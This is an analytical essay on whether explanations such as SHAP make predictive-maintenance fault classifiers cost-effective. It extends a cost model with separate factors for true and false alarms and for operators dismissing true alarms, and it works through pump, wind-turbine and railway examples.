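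Most plants would inspect a pump before overhauling it. If an inspection costs a fraction λ of full maintenance, a false alarm wastes only λ*m*, and the condition becomes

$$\mathrm{TP}\,(f-m)>\lambda\,\mathrm{FP}\,m\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{m}{f}<\frac{\mathrm{TP}}{\mathrm{TP}+\lambda\,\mathrm{FP}}$$

The pump example had 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. If every alarm leads to full maintenance, the alarms save money only if maintenance costs less than 15% of what a failure costs. If an inspection costs a tenth of full maintenance, the limit rises to 65%. Cheap inspections can make up for poor precision even when alarms come without explanations. Hughes and colleagues mostly leave λ out because they did not want to guess how plants carry out inspections.

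### What an explanation would have to save

The explanatory factor α is the expected cost of maintenance guided by an explanation, divided by its cost without one. An α of 0.8 means that explanations make maintenance 20% cheaper. To compare classifiers, Hughes and colleagues divide the saving from a classifier by the saving from a perfect classifier that gives no explanations. They call the result the cost-effectiveness ratio:

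$$\mathrm{CER}=\frac{\mathrm{TP}\,(f-\alpha m)-\mathrm{FP}\,\alpha m}{(\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FN})(f-m)}$$

To allow for inspections, they multiply FP by λ. The ratio can exceed 1 if explanations make maintenance cheap enough.

Misses appear only in the denominator, where α has no effect, so explaining them has no benefit in this model. This is realistic for operators, who rarely see explanations of misses. But it leaves out developers, who might use such explanations to repair the classifier and prevent later misses.

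The main example uses two classifiers trained on *EngineFaultDB* (Vergara, Ramos and colleagues, 2023), a data set of car-engine faults. For one type of fault, a neural network had a precision of 0.9986 and a much simpler model had 0.647. Hughes and colleagues call the simple model a linear regression, but *EngineFaultDB* lists a logistic regression. With either type of regression, an engineer can see how much weight it gives each measurement.

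With explanations, the simple model pays for itself if α*m*/*f* is below 0.647, where *m* is the cost of maintenance, *f* is the cost of a failure, and α is the fraction of the maintenance cost that remains with explanations. If the explanations cut maintenance costs by 35.3%, α is 0.647, and the model pays for itself whenever maintenance costs less than a failure. The neural network's limit is practically the same, so the two models would then be equally cost-efficient.

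Explanations would have to save the 35.3%, and nobody measured whether they do. The engine data came from controlled laboratory tests, and the example includes no repair costs. Both precisions would probably be lower in a fleet where faults are rarer than in the laboratory.

The comparison also works only because both models caught nearly all the faults of this type. When α equals the precision, the cost-effectiveness ratio reduces to the classifier's recall. If the simple model had caught only 90% of the faults and maintenance cost a tenth as much as a failure, it could match a perfect classifier only if explanations made maintenance free. In a simulation of 300 components, Hughes and colleagues found that no explanation could make the less accurate model as cost-effective as the better one if maintenance cost less than 22% of a failure. When maintenance cost half as much as a failure, explanations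 had to cut maintenance costs by 37%.

A plant that adds SHAP to its existing classifier loses no accuracy, because the predictions stay the same. Any α below 1 is therefore a gain, apart from the cost of producing and reading the charts. The important question for operators is whether α is below 1 for false alarms as well as true ones.

### One factor for true and false alarms

The formula applies the same α to false alarms and real faults, so explaining a false alarm saves as much as explaining a real fault. Each alarm adds (1 − α)*m* to the total gain. If 80% of the alarms are false, 80% of the gain comes from explaining false alarms, and the formula gives a larger gain for a classifier that raises more of them.

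This assumption is doubtful because explanations save money in different ways for true and false alarms. If the pump is failing, an attribution chart can lead the technician to the right part and shorten the repair. If the pump is sound, the chart can help only by letting the technician find that out sooner. This may happen if vibration dominates the chart and the technician checks the accelerometer first. But the same chart could lead the technician to open up a healthy bearing, which would make the false alarm more expensive than it would be without an explanation.

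The remedy is to split α into α<sub>T</sub> for true alarms and α<sub>F</sub> for false ones. As an illustration with invented numbers, take 20 true alarms and 80 false ones, with *f* = 10, *m* = 1 and full maintenance after every alarm:

| Effect of explanations | Calculation | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 9 − 80 × 1 | 100 |
| Halve the cost of every alarm | 20 × 9.5 − 80 × 0.5 | 150 |
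| Halve the cost of true alarms only | 20 × 9.5 − 80 × 1 | 110 |
| Halve the cost of false alarms only | 20 × 9 − 80 × 0.5 | 140 |
| Make false alarms 25% more expensive | 20 × 9 − 80 × 1.25 | 80 |

With a single α of 0.5, the explanations appear to be worth 50, but 40 of that depends on them helping with false alarms. If they help only with real faults, they are worth 10.

### When operators dismiss true alarms

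An operator who learns to recognize false alarms may also dismiss some true ones. Each true alarm wrongly dismissed costs 9 in the illustration, because the plant saves 1 on maintenance and then pays 10 for the failure. If explanations halve the cost of false alarms, the gain of 40 disappears if operators dismiss about 4.4 of the 20 true alarms, or 22%. With four dismissals the net saving is 104, still slightly better than without explanations, and with five it is 95. These figures count only dismissals that would not have happened without the explanation.

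The general break-even share of true alarms is

$$d^*=\frac{\lambda\,(1-\alpha_F)\,\mathrm{FP}\,m}{\mathrm{TP}\,(f-m)}$$

The 22% break-even share depends heavily on the cost of an inspection. If an inspection costs a tenth as much as full maintenance, the 80 false alarms cost only 8 in total, and halving that cost saves 4. A single wrongly dismissed alarm would then cost more than twice what the explanations save in total, and the break-even share falls to 2.2%. Raising the cost of a failure from 10 to 100, with full maintenance after every alarm, lowers the break-even share to 2.0%.

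How explanations save time also matters. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people decide whether to check an AI's prediction by weighing the time and effort against the benefits. On this account, explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking easier, and make little difference when checking takes about as much effort as before. A chart that shows a technician which sensor to test with a handheld instrument makes the check easier, so the technician spends less time on false alarms and still notices true ones. A chart that only makes an alarm look doubtful saves time because the technician skips the check. A record of time spent would show the same improvement in both cases.

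Skipping checks saves money only if operators choose well which alarms to skip. Suppose they dismiss some alarms from the screen at no cost and treat the rest as before. In the illustration, dismissing all 80 false alarms would save 80 and dismissing all 20 true ones would lose 180, so operators must be more than 2.25 times as likely to dismiss a false alarm as a true one to come out ahead. Dismissing half of all alarms at random would cut the net saving from 100 to 50. If alarms pay for themselves, the true ones are worth more in total than the false ones cost, so dismissing both at the same rate always loses money. Even a rule that dismissed 60% of the false alarms and 40% of the true ones, as in the earlier example about dominant features, would lower the net saving to 76.

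By the same arithmetic, overreliance can look profitable. In the earlier illustration based on the radiologists, explanations led operators to act on about 9 more true pump alarms and 34 more false ones. With *f* = 10 and *m* = 1, the extra true alarms would save 81 and the extra false ones would cost 34. A plant manager could reasonably accept this trade-off, although operators may later ignore alarms if too many are false.

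### Costs from wind turbines and railways

*Hack the Wind* (2018), a competition run by the energy company EDP to predict wind-turbine failures, used a similar cost model that did not include explanations. A correct alarm saved the difference between the costs of replacing and repairing a component, and a false alarm cost an inspection. EDP estimated that a gearbox cost €100,000 to replace, €20,000 to repair and €5,000 to inspect. If explanations halved the cost of an inspection, they would have to do so for 32 false alarms to offset one true gearbox alarm that someone dismissed. The same calculation gives about 8 false alarms for generator bearings and 62 for a transformer.

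The competition also counted an alarm as false if it named the wrong component, even when another part of the turbine was about to fail. α does not separate out the cost of this error. An attribution that ranks the wrong variable first could add to that cost by sending technicians to a healthy generator while the gearbox wears out.

On railways, inspecting a suspect part can cost nearly as much as replacing it. North American freight lines use trackside infrared detectors to find overheating wheel bearings. *Defect detection in freight railcar tapered-roller bearings using vibration techniques* (Tarawneh, Montalvo and Wilson, 2021) reports that about 40% of the bearings removed from service between 2001 and 2007 had no discernible defect. An alarm can stop a train for several hours while a crew replaces the whole wheel-axle assembly, and only after a bearing is removed can a workshop find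 out that it was sound. So λ is probably close to 1, and a reliable way to recognise false alarms would be valuable.

The detectors also missed 124 severely defective bearings between 2010 and 2018, and 117 of these caused derailments with total damage of about $36 million, or roughly $300,000 each. Tarawneh and colleagues don't give the cost of a replacement. If a failure cost ten times as much as a replacement and explanations halved the cost of false alarms, the break-even share would be about 4%. That is much lower than the 22% in the illustration because only 40% of the removals were unnecessary, which leaves less to save.

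### Repeated alarms

These calculations treat every alarm as a separate event, but a failing pump may raise an alarm every day until it breaks. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) uses a cost model to compare fault detectors and acknowledges this problem, since the model counts each short stretch of sensor data separately. In practice, the cost depends on when the first alarm comes and on whether repeated alarms during the same fault add to it.

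Repeated alarms can make a wrong dismissal less costly, because the operator gets another chance. If each fault raised two alarms and operators judged them independently, they could dismiss up to 47% of true alarms without dismissing both alarms for more than 22% of faults. But an operator who has blamed the first alarm on a loose sensor will probably blame the second on it too.

When false alarms repeat, explaining one can also prevent later ones, a benefit that α leaves out because the formula holds the number of false alarms fixed. Suppose one loose accelerometer causes 10 of the 80 false alarms. If the explanation of the first leads a technician to tighten the accelerometer, the plant avoids the other nine, in addition to reducing the cost of the first. Avoiding those nine saves 9, as much as preventing one pump failure.

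### What a plant would have to measure

A plant that wants to use the model needs the following:

| Quantity | How the plant could measure it |
|---|---|
| Numbers of true and false alarms | Record what technicians found after each alarm |
| *f* and *m* | Add up repair bills and lost production for failures and planned maintenance |
| λ | Record the time and parts spent on alarms that proved false |
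| α<sub>T</sub> and α<sub>F</sub> | Show explanations for a random half of the alarms, and compare costs separately for true and false ones |
| Share of true alarms dismissed | Inspect a random sample of dismissed alarms, with and without explanations |

The last of these is the hardest to obtain, because operators who dismiss an alarm don't normally have the machine inspected. Without the extra inspections, the plant would learn of a wrong dismissal only when the machine failed, and might record the failure as a miss by the classifier.

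There seem to be no published field measurements of inspection time or dismissal rates for industrial alarms with and without explanations. The time reportedly saved in the Singapore chiller study can't be converted into a value of α without a figure for how much was saved.

The closest measurements come from the fraud experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, in which analysts took 67 seconds per order with SHAP and 51 with the score alone. If time were the only cost, α would be about 1.3, so there would be no gain to offset any wrong dismissals. The times are averages over fraudulent and legitimate orders, so they can't give separate estimates of α<sub>T</sub> and α<sub>F</sub>. Sixteen extra seconds at a screen would also matter little in a plant where an inspection takes an hour. The cost there depends mainly on whether anyone goes to the machine and what they do once they arrive.

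How much evidence a plant needs depends on its break-even share. If operators see explanations for 13 true alarms and dismiss none of them, the plant can be 95% confident that the dismissal rate is below the illustration's break-even share of 22%. If inspections are cheap and the break-even share is 2.2%, the plant would need about 134 true alarms with no dismissals.
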